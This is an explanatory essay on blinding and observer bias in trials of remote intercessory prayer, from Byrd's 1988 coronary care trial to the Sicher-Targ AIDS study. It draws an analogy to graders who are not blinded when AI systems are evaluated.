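# Blinded Trials of Remote Prayer and the Problem of Unblinded Graders in AI Evaluation

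## What it means to blind the person who scores the outcome

Between 1988 and 2006, several teams of medical researchers tested whether intercessory prayer, which is prayer on behalf of someone else, helps patients when the people praying are distant strangers. They used randomised trials, the standard test for new drugs, in which chance decides which patients get the treatment and which serve as controls. Some early trials reported a benefit, often on a scoring system the researchers had created for the study. The large later trials ran at several hospitals, with assessors who did not know which patients had strangers praying for them, and found no benefit.

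In a trial of remote prayer, somebody has to decide whether each patient did well or badly, and that person may know which group the patient belongs to. People who evaluate AI systems have a similar problem. When a question has no answer that a computer can check, they ask a person or a language model (a program trained to produce text) to grade the responses, and the grader may know or guess which system wrote each one. In both settings, the outcome assessor is the person or model that decides what result a patient, an answer or a system gets. A language model in that role is called a model grader.

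Applying prayer trials to AI evaluation is an argument from analogy, because no prayer trial can establish how a language model grades. Knowing where a case comes from can bias how someone judges it. The same may happen in AI evaluation, but only experiments on graders can show whether it does and how strongly. Two AI systems also usually do differ in quality, so a gap between their grades may be partly or wholly deserved, whereas a sceptic about prayer expects no gap between patients who were prayed for and those who weren't.

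### Who can be blinded

Blinding means keeping someone in a study from knowing which group or system a case belongs to. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on reporting randomised trials, credits Benjamin Franklin with the first use of blinding in an experiment. Franklin blindfolded people so that they could not tell when he was applying mesmerism, a popular 18th-century healing technique, and so showed it to be a sham. Franklin himself still knew when he was applying it, because only the patients were blindfolded.

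A modern trial involves many more people who could distort the result, each in a different way, if they know who received which treatment. Patients who know they have the new treatment may report feeling better or follow it more closely. Carers who know may offer extra treatment. Data collectors may repeat a measurement that looks wrong in one group but accept a similar one in the other. Outcome assessors may score doubtful cases in the treatment's favour. Statisticians may choose the time point that makes the treatment look best, or find reasons to exclude patients whose results are inconvenient.

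Prayer trials also involve an intercessor, the person who prays. Researchers cannot fully blind intercessors, who normally need at least a name to pray for. But an intercessor who never meets the patients or the ward staff has no ordinary way to change what goes into the record.

Readers cannot tell from the phrase "double-blind" which of these people were blind. Lang and Stroup (2020), in *Who knew?*, counted eleven groups or individuals whom researchers might blind, which makes 55 possible pairs. Even the five groups that guidance most often names make ten pairs. Physicians also disagree about what the phrase means. Devereaux, Manns and colleagues (2001), in *Physician Interpretations and Textbook Definitions of Blinding Terminology in Randomized Controlled Trials*, found that 91 physicians gave 17 different combinations of blinded groups, and only 38% chose the most common one.

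Trials described as "double-blind" also differ in whom they blind. CONSORT cites a survey of researchers from 200 such trials, which had blinded 18 different combinations of people. About one trial in five had left patients, carers or data collectors unblinded. Lang and Stroup describe another sample, in which 41 of 83 published "double-blind" reports didn't identify any blinded group. So researchers can call a prayer trial double-blind in good faith even if the person who graded the patients' recovery had seen the list of patients being prayed for.

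Lang and Stroup propose replacing the term "double-blind" with a table that lists each party, what information was withheld from them, how it was withheld, and whether the method worked. In their model table, the outcome assessors do not know the study's purpose, the patients' characteristics, or which group each patient was in.

Blinding can also fail partway through, when the assessor learns from a label, hint or inference which group or system a case belongs to. This is called unmasking, and it does more damage when each group has a fixed code. If every treated patient is labeled A and every control B, one slip can unmask the whole trial, whereas with a separate code for each patient it would unmask only one case. An AI comparison has the same weakness if one system's answers are always labeled A. Asking people at the end to guess the groups is a poor check on blinding, because they may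 guess correctly even if it held, simply by seeing a patient recover and inferring that the patient was treated.

### Terms for the trials and for AI evaluation

The examples in this table are invented illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | Hospital example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | Keeping the next assignment unknown until a patient has enrolled | The enrolling nurse cannot see whether the next envelope holds "prayer" or "control" | A tester deciding whether to include a question cannot see which system will get it |
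| Endpoint | An outcome on which a study compares its groups | Deaths within 30 days | Share of programming tasks solved |
| Subjective outcome | An outcome that depends on the assessor's judgement | A doctor's rating of how severe a patient's heart failure is | A grader's rating of how helpful an answer is |
| Objective outcome | An outcome that leaves the assessor little room for judgement | Death from any cause | Whether a program returns the right number on a fixed test |
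| Observer bias | Systematic error in recorded outcomes caused by what the assessor knows or expects | A doctor who knows that a patient is in the prayer group rates a doubtful recovery as good | A grader who sees a famous developer's name passes a doubtful answer |

Allocation concealment and blinding are easy to confuse because both involve hiding the groups. Concealment hides a patient's group until the patient has been assigned to it, and blinding hides it afterwards. If a nurse learns that the next envelope contains a prayer assignment and saves it for a healthier patient, the prayer group will do better, and even a fully blinded assessor will record the difference. To prevent this, one team quoted in the CONSORT guideline put aluminium foil inside its envelopes so that nobody could read them against a strong light, and videotaped them to check that they were still sealed when the patients'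 names were written on them. According to the guideline, concealment is always possible, but blinding sometimes is not.

An assessor's knowledge of who received which treatment can bias the scoring of subjective outcomes. Schulz and Grimes (2002), in *Blinding in randomised trials*, advised readers to put more trust in results when researchers had at least blinded the outcome assessment, except for objective outcomes such as death. Some outcomes that seem objective still depend on judgment. Length of stay in hospital is measured in days, but a doctor decides when a patient goes home, as Barcot, Dosenovic and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing risk of bias judgments for blinding of outcome assessors in Cochrane reviews*. A count of the tasks an AI agent has finished can also depend on judgment, if somebody had to decide what "finished" meant.

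Observer bias is also called detection bias or ascertainment bias. It can affect even an honest assessor who expects a certain result and has to judge a doubtful case. In medicine, Barcot and colleagues cite an average exaggeration of 36% in the odds ratios for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. Specialists often misjudge the risk of this bias. Barcot's team checked 8,656 ratings of it in systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, and found that 22% did not follow Cochrane's own handbook. The most common error was to rate the risk as low when the reviewers' stated reasons did not support any firm rating.

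### Why remote prayer is an unusual test case

Most treatments give clues about which group a patient is in. Drugs have tastes and side effects, and even a small mismatch in colour or flavour between a drug and its placebo can unblind a trial. A surgeon knows which operation took place. Distant prayer gives no such clues, because the patient cannot feel it and the doctor sees no side effects that would reveal the group. Researchers need no placebo and only have to keep secret the list of who is being prayed for. They can blind patients, carers and assessors together with very little effort, so leaving an assessor unblinded in a prayer trial is an avoidable lapse.

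Researchers cannot stop relatives and friends from praying for the controls, so the trials test extra prayer by strangers. Those prayers for the controls could hide a real benefit, but it is hard to see how they could create a false one.

The trials are informative for a second reason, which depends on what the reader already believes. The difference that a trial reports between its groups is a sum:

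reported difference = real effect + bias + chance

For a reader who thinks distant prayer does nothing, any effect found in a trial is error, so a run of positive trials shows how far the method can mislead.

Writers on parapsychology, the study of telepathy, precognition and the like, have made this argument. Allan Crossman (2009), in *Parapsychology*, asked readers to imagine a control group for science, made up of people who run experiments and publish journals just as scientists do but study something that doesn't exist. Crossman thought that parapsychologists were that group, and that scientists should tighten their procedures until parapsychologists using them got few positive results. Scott Alexander (2014), in *The Control Group Is Out Of Control*, compared the field's successes to a very large placebo effect in science. Wagenmakers, Borsboom and colleagues (2016), in *A Skeptical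 Eye on Psi*, argued that researchers cannot safely use a method to establish anything else if it reliably finds psychic powers, and that other fields should adopt methods that expose such findings as false. These writers were not discussing hospital prayer, but their reasoning also applies to it for anyone who thinks it similarly unlikely to work.

One objection is that this argument assumes prayer does not work. Someone who believes in prayer can take a well-run positive trial as evidence, and rejecting the trial on that assumption does not answer them. Commenters on Crossman's essay raised this objection. One asked whether proper analysis wouldn't reveal any errors in the studies. Another recalled that many people rejected Newton's gravity as magic because it acted at a distance.

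If prayer has no effect, the positive results measure error. This reasoning would be circular as an argument against prayer, because it assumes there is no effect. Wagenmakers and colleagues, who are firm sceptics, concede that nobody should set the probability of an effect at exactly zero. They cite Cromwell's rule, statistician Dennis Lindley's principle that someone who gives a claim zero probability can never learn from evidence. They add that the rule also applies to believers, who should allow some probability that they are mistaken.

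A positive result is weaker evidence when an unblinded assessor raises the false-positive rate. Suppose a reader gives prayer a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, and a trial would come out positive 80% of the time if prayer worked and 5% of the time if it did not. A positive result multiplies the odds by 16, which raises the probability to about 1 in 63. If an unblinded assessor raises the false-positive rate to 40%, the same result only doubles the original odds. Repeating the trial does not solve this problem. One commenter on Crossman's essay calculated that 332 results, each favouring a hypothesis by two to one, would bring a claim with prior odds of one in 10^100 to even odds. Others replied that the results must be independent, and that repeating one experiment can rule out luck but not a flaw present in every run.

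If prayer helps patients, the benefit should not depend on whether the assessor knows who was prayed for. Believers and sceptics can therefore both accept a comparison of blinded and unblinded assessment without first agreeing on whether prayer works.

A different objection is that people who study psychic powers make a poor control group, because their whole discipline is at stake in a way that a biologist's is not. This seems right about the amount of error. Enthusiasts for an unlikely treatment may make more or larger errors than other researchers, so the amount of error in prayer trials is a poor estimate of the amount elsewhere. But researchers in other fields make the same kinds of error.

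### Three explanations for a false positive

We can know that a result is wrong without knowing which error produced it. Apart from fraud, three explanations matter most for the prayer trials, and they require different remedies.

One source of bias is that the assessors knew which group each patient was in. This observer bias can change ratings of severity or recovery but can hardly change a count of deaths, and blinding the assessors removes it.

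Blinding the assessor does not protect against researchers choosing the endpoint after they have seen the data, because every individual record may be accurate while the choice among them is biased. CONSORT asks researchers to fix in advance what they will measure, with which instrument, in what form for each patient, how they will combine the figures, and at what date. Any of these choices, if left open, lets researchers pick the most favourable result. A depression trial that scores patients at four visits, and can report either the average score or the share of patients whose score halved, has eight results to choose from on one scale. An AI developer can do the same by running a new system on a dozen tests and then announcing that the two it won were the important ones. The remedy is to register the endpoint beforehand. Keeping the statistician blind also helps, since it is difficult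 to favour a group without knowing which it is.

The remaining explanation is chance across many comparisons. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. Twenty independent comparisons of a useless treatment will produce one such difference on average, and the probability of at least one is 64%. This can happen even if nobody knew who was in which group or did anything improper. Chance can affect deaths as easily as ratings, particularly when the numbers are small. The best protection is a new trial with the same endpoint.

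These errors can occur together. In *Evaluating Extraordinary Claims*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig found signs of all three in the cardiologist Randolph Byrd's 1988 trial, which had an unblinded assistant, a scoring method introduced late, and few significant results among some thirty variables. In other trials the errors occur separately. Observer bias is a poor explanation for a benefit if blinded assessors reported it or if the endpoint was death. Counting such a trial as a case of observer bias would overstate the prayer trials' value as evidence about graders.

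## The coronary care trials and their new scoring systems, 1988 to 2001

Before Byrd, researchers had run two small trials of intercessory prayer, and neither found a clear benefit. Joyce and Welldon's 1965 trial had only 19 pairs of patients, according to *prayer and healing*, a critical review from the Freedom From Religion Foundation. Posner's *God in the CCU?* (1990) reports that the patients had rheumatic disease, and that the prayer group did better in the first half of the trial and the control group in the second. Collipp's 1969 trial, in children with leukaemia, found no statistically significant difference.

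### Byrd's trial in San Francisco

Byrd (1988), in *Positive therapeutic effects of intercessory prayer in a coronary care unit population*, reported a positive result from a much larger trial. Between August 1982 and May 1983 he enrolled 393 patients admitted to San Francisco General Hospital's coronary care unit, the ward for people with heart attacks and other acute heart trouble. Another 57 declined to take part. A computer-generated list assigned 192 patients to the prayer group and 201 to the control group. Each patient in the prayer group had three to seven intercessors, all born-again Christians, who prayed outside the hospital every day until the patient went home. Byrd asked them to pray for a rapid recovery and for the prevention of complications and death.

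The groups did not differ significantly in deaths, days on the unit, days in hospital, or the number of medicines patients took home. Byrd also tracked 26 kinds of new problem or treatment, and six were significantly less common in the prayer group, by the usual 5% threshold. The differences were 7 percentage points for antibiotics, 6 each for heart failure and for needing a breathing tube or ventilator, and 5 each for pneumonia, cardiopulmonary arrest and diuretics (drugs that clear excess fluid).

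Byrd told readers not to treat these six differences as statistically significant, because he had examined so many variables. The 29 comparisons were also far from independent. If they had been independent, luck alone would have produced six or more such differences only about 0.3% of the time. But as Posner points out, heart failure leads to diuretics, pneumonia to antibiotics, and either illness can put a patient on a ventilator or stop the heart. One patient with severe pneumonia can therefore add to most of the six counts. If the control group happened to contain a few more very sick people, that could produce all six differences.

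Byrd used two methods to get around this problem. One was a multivariate analysis, which tests whether many variables together distinguish the groups. It gave P < .0001, meaning that chance alone would produce so clear a separation less than once in 10,000 trials. The analysis selected three variables: ventilation, antibiotics and diuretics. If it selected them because they separated the groups best, the P value overstates the evidence, since it does not account for this selection.

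He also used a new severity score, which graded each patient's whole stay as good, intermediate or bad. *Intercessory Prayer and ICU Outcome*, a summary for clinicians, gives the full breakdown of the grades.

| Hospital course | Prayer group (192 patients) | Control group (201 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 85% | 73% |
| Intermediate | 1% | 5% |
| Bad | 14% | 22% |

The difference was significant at P < .01. The percentages correspond to about 163 patients graded good, 2 intermediate and 27 bad in the prayer group, and 147, 10 and 44 in the control group. About half of the chi-square statistic, from which the test computes its P value, comes from the intermediate grade, which held only about twelve patients. The result therefore depends heavily on where Byrd drew the lines between grades, and regrading a handful of patients would make it non-significant.

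Norvig's *Evaluating Extraordinary Claims* criticises Byrd's scoring method because, according to Norvig, Byrd devised it after the data were in, when he was no longer blinded. If Norvig is right, Byrd knew which patients had intercessors when he decided what counted as a bad stay. Byrd presented the score as a way to overcome the statistical limits of his 26 comparisons, which is consistent with Norvig's account but does not settle when he devised it.

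Accounts also differ on who was blinded during the trial. The patients had signed consent forms, so they knew about the trial but not which group they were in. Posner, who quotes Byrd's paper at length, writes that the doctors, the ward staff and Byrd did not know the groups either. Norvig agrees about Byrd and the patients, but writes that Byrd's assistant Janet Greene, who dealt with patients and entered data, did know the groups.

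Norvig's claim about Greene is second-hand, and his account appears to contain at least one mistake. He says that seven patients in the control group and two in the prayer group had cardiopulmonary arrests. That would be a gap of about 2.4 percentage points, but Posner reports a gap of 5, so Norvig probably mistook percentages for head counts. The claim about Greene still seems a serious possibility, though not an established fact.

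The prayer group did better on complications but not on deaths. Observer bias would produce this pattern, but so would a score designed late or an unlucky control group. Byrd was not a neutral party. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Can Science Even Test Prayers?* notes that he ended his paper by thanking God for answering the prayers. His belief is a good reason to want the score fixed before anyone could see the groups, though it is not evidence that he misjudged anything.

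### A second hospital and a second score

Eleven years later, Harris, Gowda and colleagues tried to replicate Byrd's findings at the Mid America Heart Institute in Kansas City (*A randomized, controlled trial of the effects of remote, intercessory prayer*, 1999). They assigned 1,013 patients to two groups over twelve months and analysed 990 of them, 466 in the prayer group and 524 in usual care.

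At the start, the study coordinator tossed a coin to decide whether patients with odd or even medical record numbers would receive prayer. The hospital chaplain's secretary then assigned each new patient by that rule, according to *Intercessory Prayer and Patient Outcomes in Coronary Care Units* (Apgar, 2000). For each patient in the prayer group, the leader of one of 15 prayer teams received a call with the patient's first name and telephoned the other four members. The team prayed daily for 28 days for a speedy recovery with no complications. The intercessors knew only the patients' first names, whereas Byrd's had received news of their patients' progress.

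Harris's team kept the trial secret from both patients and medical staff. This required the hospital's review board to waive consent, and some doctors later objected that patients might find the experiment offensive or even blasphemous. But the secrecy made the measurements more reliable. Many of the events the team counted were treatments that doctors chose to give, such as antibiotics or a heart procedure, and doctors who did not know about the trial had no reason to treat its two groups differently.

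The researchers could find no validated measure of how well a stay in a coronary care unit had gone, so they asked four other clinicians at the institute to develop one. Reviewers who did not know which group each patient was in went through the charts afterward and recorded which events on a list had happened. The weighted score gave each event points according to its severity, such as 1 point for antibiotics and 3 for a test of the heart's electrical system. The unweighted score counted events, and in both versions a higher score meant a worse stay.

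The prayer group averaged 6.35 on the weighted score and the usual-care group 7.13, a difference of 11% (P = .04). On the unweighted score the averages were 2.7 and 3.0, also with P = .04. The weighted difference of 0.78 points is smaller than the one point a patient received for needing antibiotics. The groups did not differ in length of stay on the unit or in the hospital.

Harris's team also graded their patients with Byrd's good, intermediate and bad score and found no significant difference. Posner (2000) points out in *Another controversial effort to establish the medical efficacy of intercessory prayer* that they found none on any of Byrd's six complications either. Harris's team suggested two reasons. Byrd's patients had all agreed to join a prayer trial, which may have selected people receptive to prayer, and his intercessors had known more about them. Either reason might explain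 a weaker effect in Kansas City, but neither explains why the same patients would show an effect on one score and not on the other.

Harris and colleagues nonetheless said their findings supported Byrd's conclusions, and later cited the two trials together as grounds for further research. This seems too generous, because each trial found its benefit on a score that its own investigators had made or commissioned. Harris's trial in Kansas City did not reproduce Byrd's San Francisco result on Byrd's score, and Posner notes that Harris's team did not mention how Byrd's patients would have fared on the Kansas City score.

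### What the letter writers found

In June 2000 *Archives of Internal Medicine*, which had published the trial, printed fifteen letters about it, with a reply from Harris's team and a correction.

Several writers doubted that the new score measured anything useful. Sloan and Bagiella (2000), in *Data Without a Prayer*, observed that on the unweighted version a patient who dies on the unit (one event) scores better than one who needs antibiotics, arterial monitoring and drugs for angina (three events). The weighted version avoids this problem but is only valid if its weights are right, for example if a test of the heart's electrical system is exactly three times as bad as a course of antibiotics. The trial's raters had agreed on 96% of the scoring in eleven randomly chosen cases. Sloan and Bagiella replied that agreement does not make the score a measure of health, since raters would also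 agree about hair colour.

Harris's team conceded that nobody had validated the score, but defended it as intuitively reasonable and said they had applied it equally and blindly to both groups. This defence works better against a charge of bias than against Sloan and Bagiella's criticism. Even a poor measure of illness should not favour either group on average if it is applied blindly, but it leaves readers unsure what a difference of 0.78 points means for a patient.

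Karis and Karis (2000), in *Intercessory Prayer*, added up the events in the trial's published table and got 1,436 for usual care and 1,173 for the prayer group. Dividing by the number of patients in each group gives 2.74 and 2.52 events per patient, rather than the reported 3.0 and 2.7. The difference is then 0.22 rather than 0.30, and would not be statistically significant.

The authors' correction accounted for the missing points. The table omitted the extra points given to patients who had an artery opened and also received a stent (a small tube that holds the artery open) or treatment with a rotablator (a drill that clears it). The team had also counted stress tests, which check how the heart copes with exertion, but left them out of the published list of events.

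| | Usual care | Prayer group |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the published table | 1,436 | 1,173 |
| Extra points for combined artery procedures | 88 | 59 |
| Stress tests | 44 | 26 |
| Total points | 1,568 | 1,258 |
| Patients | 524 | 466 |
| Points per patient | 2.99 | 2.70 |

So the reported averages were right, and the error the Karises had found was in the description. Their letter still exposed that about a quarter of the gap between the groups came from scoring rules that readers of the original paper could not have known about. The correction also reported that moving stress tests from the fourth severity category to the second changes the average weighted scores to 6.97 and 6.24 and raises the P value from .04 to .05, the edge of significance.

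Another letter, Price's *Does Prayer Really Set One Apart?* (2000), concerned the Swan-Ganz catheter, a tube that doctors thread into the heart to measure pressures. It carried 3 points and was the only item on the list that differed between the groups at the 5% level. Price bet that the overall result would lose its significance without it. Harris's team replied that the catheter contributed more than any other event, but that removing it only reduced the difference from 11% to 9%. They did not say whether the 9% difference was still significant.

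### How many chances to find something

Van der Does (2000), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Prayer?*, argued that the trial had given luck too many opportunities. By his count, the researchers had made three comparisons with a threshold of .05 and another 34, one for each clinical event, with a threshold of .005. The chance of at least one false positive follows from the chance of having none:

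- No false positive in three tests at .05: 0.95³ = 0.857
- No false positive in 34 tests at .005: 0.995³⁴ = 0.843
- No false positive in any of the 37: 0.857 × 0.843 = 0.723
- At least one false positive: 1 − 0.723 = 0.277

If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is about 28%. Van der Does gave 30% because he added the separate chances for the two sets of tests (0.14 and 0.16), which counts twice the cases where both sets give a false positive. The error makes little difference to his argument, because either figure means the tests would produce a false positive more than a quarter of the time, while the paper described its result as a 1-in-25 event.

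The authors replied that the overall scores needed no adjustment because they had named those scores in advance as the primary outcomes. They treated length of stay as a secondary outcome and said they had used a stricter threshold of .001 for the individual events. With that threshold, Van der Does's calculation gives about 17%.

The authors are right in principle that an outcome named in advance keeps its 5% false-positive rate however many others the team measures. Smith and Fisher, who had obtained the trial's protocol from Harris, criticised the trial harshly in *The Effect of Remote Intercessory Prayer on Clinical Outcomes* (2000) but did not accuse the team of switching outcomes. However, the trial had two primary scores, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive would be just under 10% if the scores were independent, but because they were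 two versions of the same score, it lies somewhere between 5% and 10%. The trial's stated aim also included a shorter stay, which it did not find.

Hamm (2000), in *No Effect of Intercessory Prayer Has Been Proven*, made a similar point without relying on any claim about what the researchers had planned. He counted 40 measures, of which two were significant, the number that chance would produce on average. Those two were the weighted and unweighted versions of the same score. When he widened the margin of error to allow for all 40 measures, the data were compatible with anything from 0.76 fewer events per patient in the prayer group to 0.16 more.

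Chance seems to be the most natural explanation for anyone who thinks prayer unlikely to work, since a result at P = .04 can occur without a hidden flaw in the trial. Van der Does first offered a rival theory, that he had healed the prayer group himself by telepathy from the Netherlands, and then said he would accept chance as the explanation.

### The patients who left before the prayers began

Hoover and Margolick (2000), in *Questions on the Design and Findings*, noticed a difference between the groups larger than any the trial team had discussed. The team had excluded patients who went home within 24 hours, which removed 18 of 484 patients (3.7%) from the prayer group and 5 of 529 (0.9%) from the usual care group. Chance would produce a gap that wide less than once in 200 trials. Prayer could not have caused it in any ordinary way, since the prayers started on average 1.6 days after admission.

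The exclusions probably made prayer look less effective. Patients who leave within a day tend to be the least ill, and more of them were excluded from the prayer group. If the analysis had included all 23 excluded patients with scores of zero, the gap on the weighted score would have grown from 0.78 to about 0.95.

The imbalance is troubling because it may mean that the prayer group was healthier from the start. If so, some of the patients who remained were probably healthier too, and blinded reviewers would have recorded their lower scores accurately. Hoover and Margolick suggested that this could happen because a patient's record number never changes, so someone who kept returning for brief stays would be assigned to the same group every time. Harris's team replied that they had counted no patient twice. They could not readily explain the early discharges, but thought the method of assignment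 was unlikely to be responsible.

Luck could again explain the imbalance. Hoover and Margolick were looking for oddities, and people who search a trial for oddities usually find some. Norvig, who also discusses the imbalance, prefers this explanation to the suspicion that somebody steered healthier patients into the prayer group. The unequal group sizes, which another correspondent questioned, are less remarkable. If each of 1,013 patients is equally likely to have an odd or an even number, a split at least as uneven as 484 to 529 occurs in about one trial in six.

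### Could the chart reviewers have known?

Harris's reviewers were supposed to be blinded, so observer bias could explain the result only if the blinding failed. Smith and Fisher thought that it might have failed. The protocol told investigators that odd and even patient numbers separated the groups, and each patient's number was visible throughout the chart. A reviewer could therefore separate the two groups, and needed only the result of the coin toss to know which one had the intercessors. This is an extreme case of the weakness of a fixed group code. Smith and Fisher also found it suspicious that the prayer group did better on clinical events, which they considered open to interpretation, but not on length of stay.

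Harris's team admitted that the odd-even method was "less than optimal" and said they would use a method harder to detect in future. They also argued that reviewers had little room for judgement because they only had to record whether each event on a fixed list had happened.

The authors' case is stronger, but it doesn't settle the question. Nobody produced evidence that a reviewer learned the result of the toss, and a reviewer who guessed had an even chance of guessing wrong and harming the prayer group's score. Smith and Fisher replied that a trial biased in that direction might never have been published, which is possible but could be said of almost any positive trial. The records also show whether a patient received antibiotics, so even a reviewer who knew the groups could not have changed much. A reviewer trying to help the prayer group would also have had some reason to help it on Byrd's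 score, where it gained nothing.

The odd-even method had one more drawback, which blinding could not have fixed. A single coin toss put every patient with an even record number in one group and every patient with an odd number in the other, so the effect of prayer could not be separated from any effect of parity. Waterhouse (2000), in *Is It Prayer, or Is It Parity?*, pointed out that people have attached mystic powers to numbers for as long as they have prayed for the sick. On this evidence, he wrote, even numbers explained the recoveries as well as prayers did.

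### A trial that counted events

Aviles, Whelan and colleagues (2001), in *Intercessory prayer and cardiovascular disease progression in a coronary care unit population*, used no severity score. Between 1997 and 1999 they randomised 799 coronary care patients as they were discharged from hospital. Five intercessors prayed for each patient in the prayer group at least once a week for 26 weeks. The primary endpoint was whether, within those 26 weeks, the patient died, had a cardiac arrest, returned to hospital or visited an emergency department for heart or artery disease, or had a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. A patient who had several of these events counted only once, so a chain of related complications could not inflate the result as it may have done in Byrd's trial.

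An event occurred in 25.6% of the prayer group and 29.3% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = .25). Andrade and Radhakrishnan (2009) used this trial in *Prayer and healing* as their example of a study in which prayer made no difference.

The trial followed patients after discharge rather than during their stay, so it did not exactly repeat the earlier ones. It also could not rule out a modest benefit. The odds ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 1.14), so the data fit anything from a 40% reduction in the odds of an event to a 14% increase. A trial would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of the size observed. Even STEP, the later trial of heart-bypass patients, enrolled only 1,802 in total.

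Aviles and colleagues also divided their patients by risk. Among those at low risk, 17.0% of the prayer group had an event against 24.1% of the controls, a gap of 7 percentage points that was still not significant (P = .12). Among those at high risk, the gap was about 2 points. The team concluded that prayer, as they had delivered it, had no significant effect, and did not present the low-risk result as a discovery.

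## The AIDS distant-healing trial and its disputed blinding, 1995 to 2006

In 1998, three years before Aviles's null result, a team in San Francisco reported that distant healing had helped patients with advanced AIDS. Distant healing includes prayer and any other attempt to improve a faraway person's health by thought alone. The psychologist Fred Sicher and the psychiatrist Elisabeth Targ led the trial, and Dan Moore was its statistician. Their paper, *A Randomized Double-Blind Study of the Effect of Distant Healing*, criticised Byrd for not defining his outcomes in advance, and in 2002 a journalist made much the same criticism of them.

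### Twenty patients, then forty

The team first ran a pilot with 20 patients between July 1995 and January 1996. Four of the ten controls died, and none of the ten treated patients did. The authors acknowledged that the patients who died were older. Even without the age difference, all four deaths would fall in the same group by chance about 9% of the time.

For the second trial, which began in July 1996, the team recruited 40 new patients and matched them in pairs to keep the groups similar in age and illness. They matched on age, the number of AIDS-defining illnesses (the infections and cancers that mark the disease) and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, added the squares, and paired the patients who were closest. A random number then determined which member of each pair would receive healing.

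Forty healers took part, with an average of 17 years' experience. They included Christians, Jews, Buddhists, shamans and graduates of secular healing schools. They never met the patients. Each healer received a patient's photograph, first name, CD4 count and symptoms, and worked on that patient for about an hour a day for six days. A different healer took over every week for ten weeks, so each treated patient received roughly 60 hours of healing.

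Patients knew they had an even chance of being in the healing group but did not learn which group they were in until a year after the trial. After six months the team collected the medical charts, removed the names, and gave the charts new code numbers. According to the authors, "a study physician" then reviewed the charts without knowing which group each patient was in.

| Outcome over six months | Treated (20) | Control (20) | P |
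|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits | 185 | 260 | .01 |
| Hospital admissions | 3 | 12 | .04 |
| Days in hospital | 10 | 68 | .04 |
| New AIDS-defining illnesses | 2 | 12 | .04 |
| Average illness severity | 0.80 | 2.65 | .03 |
| Recoveries from AIDS-defining illnesses | 6 | 2 | .23 |
| Deaths | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Average change in CD4 count | +31 | +55 | .55 |
| Average change in distress (mood questionnaire) | −26 | +14 | .02 |
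| Average change in quality of life | +0.2 | −0.2 | .15 |
| Average change in physical symptoms | −0.2 | +0.1 | .31 |

Six of the eleven differences were significant. The authors called these outcomes "medical," though one was mood. They took their severity score from the Boston Health Study rather than inventing one, as Byrd and Harris had. Other researchers had already shown that the score predicted survival in AIDS patients.

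Several of the P values were fragile. When the authors recalculated them with a randomisation test, which reshuffles the patients between groups many times and counts how often a gap this large appears, the values for hospital admissions and new illnesses both rose from .04 to .06. All four patients from ethnic minorities were in the control group, and adjusting for that raised the P values for admissions and hospital days to .09 and .08. The controls' 68 hospital days came disproportionately from a few patients, since the standard deviation (6.2 days) was nearly twice the mean (3.4).

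The mood result is harder to explain. The treated patients began more distressed than the controls, scoring 62 against 43. When the authors adjusted for this, the result reversed and significantly favoured the controls, which they thought was probably due to chance. But in the published averages, the treated group finished at about 37 and the controls at about 57. For an ordinary adjustment to reverse this gap, each extra point of distress at the start would have to go with a fall of more than two extra points, so that the most distressed patients finished as the calmest. There may be a mistake in the figures or the analysis.

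### What the patients' guesses can show

Halfway through the trial, just after the healing ended, the team asked the patients which group they thought they were in. Nine of the treated patients and 13 of the controls thought they were receiving healing, and one patient in each group did not answer.

To interpret such answers, *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* proposes subtracting one group's share of "treated" guesses from the other's:

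index = share of treated patients who guess "treated" − share of controls who guess "treated"

A score of 0 means the guesses were unrelated to the patients' groups, and a score of 1 means every guess was correct. Here 9 of 19 patients in the healing group (47%) and 13 of 19 controls (68%) guessed that they were receiving healing, so the index is −0.21. With only 38 answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.10, so the check rules out a large leak but not a small one.

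Comparing the two groups' guesses matters more than counting the correct ones. In *Field Assessment of a Novel Household-Based Water Filtration Device*, a trial in the Democratic Republic of Congo, 98% of the households with a real filter guessed correctly, but 80% of those with a dummy filter also thought theirs was real. Most people had assumed their filter was real, so the 98% does not show that blinding failed. The guesses in *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching*, which concerned a procedure on the lining of the womb, show that blinding partly failed. Among the women who guessed, 83% of those who had the procedure thought they had, against 36% of those who had the placebo, an index of 0.47.

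The timing of the question also matters. When Sicher and colleagues asked patients again after six months to guess their group, treated patients who had recovered from more illnesses tended to guess correctly. They may have inferred their group from their recovery. *Maintenance of Blinding in Clinical Trials and the Implications for Studying Analgesia* adds that researchers have no established method for wording the question or analysing the answers.

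The midpoint guesses are decent evidence against a placebo effect. If treated patients had done better because they believed in the healing, they should have believed they were getting it more often than the controls did. But a patient's guess reveals nothing about what the chart reviewer knew. The authors reported no similar check on the reviewer, and the later dispute was about the reviewer and the choice of endpoint. (Testers can put the same question to an AI grader, by asking which system wrote an answer.)

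### Bronson's account

In December 2002 the journalist Po Bronson published a different history of the trial, "A Prayer Before Dying", in *Wired* magazine. *The Tragic Story of Elisabeth Targ* (Stenger, 2003) and a critical entry in The Skeptic's Dictionary, *Sicher-Targ distant healing report*, both retold and quoted his account. According to Stenger, Bronson said he had confirmed the story with Moore, the trial's statistician, and with the physicist Mark Comings, who had married Targ shortly before her death.

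In Bronson's account, the team had designed the trial to measure deaths. When Moore broke the code that hid which patients were in which group, he found that only one patient had died, which made the comparison useless. Moore thought the new AIDS drugs were a medical miracle. Targ asked him to look at physical symptoms and quality of life instead, but the treated patients had done no better on either. She then had him try mood scores and CD4 counts, which were worse for the treated group. The last data left were hospital stays and doctor visits, and there Moore found a significant difference. Targ was at a conference when she heard, and she shouted the news to her friends.

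According to The Skeptic's Dictionary, which draws on Bronson, Sicher collected the illness data later still, going back through the charts after the unblinding with a list of 23 AIDS-related illnesses. The names on the charts were blacked out, but he was familiar with all 40 patients. He believed strongly in distant healing and had put $7,500 of his own money into the pilot. Bronson also reported that one of the paper's peer reviewers would have asked for different calculations if he had known how many outcomes the team had tried.

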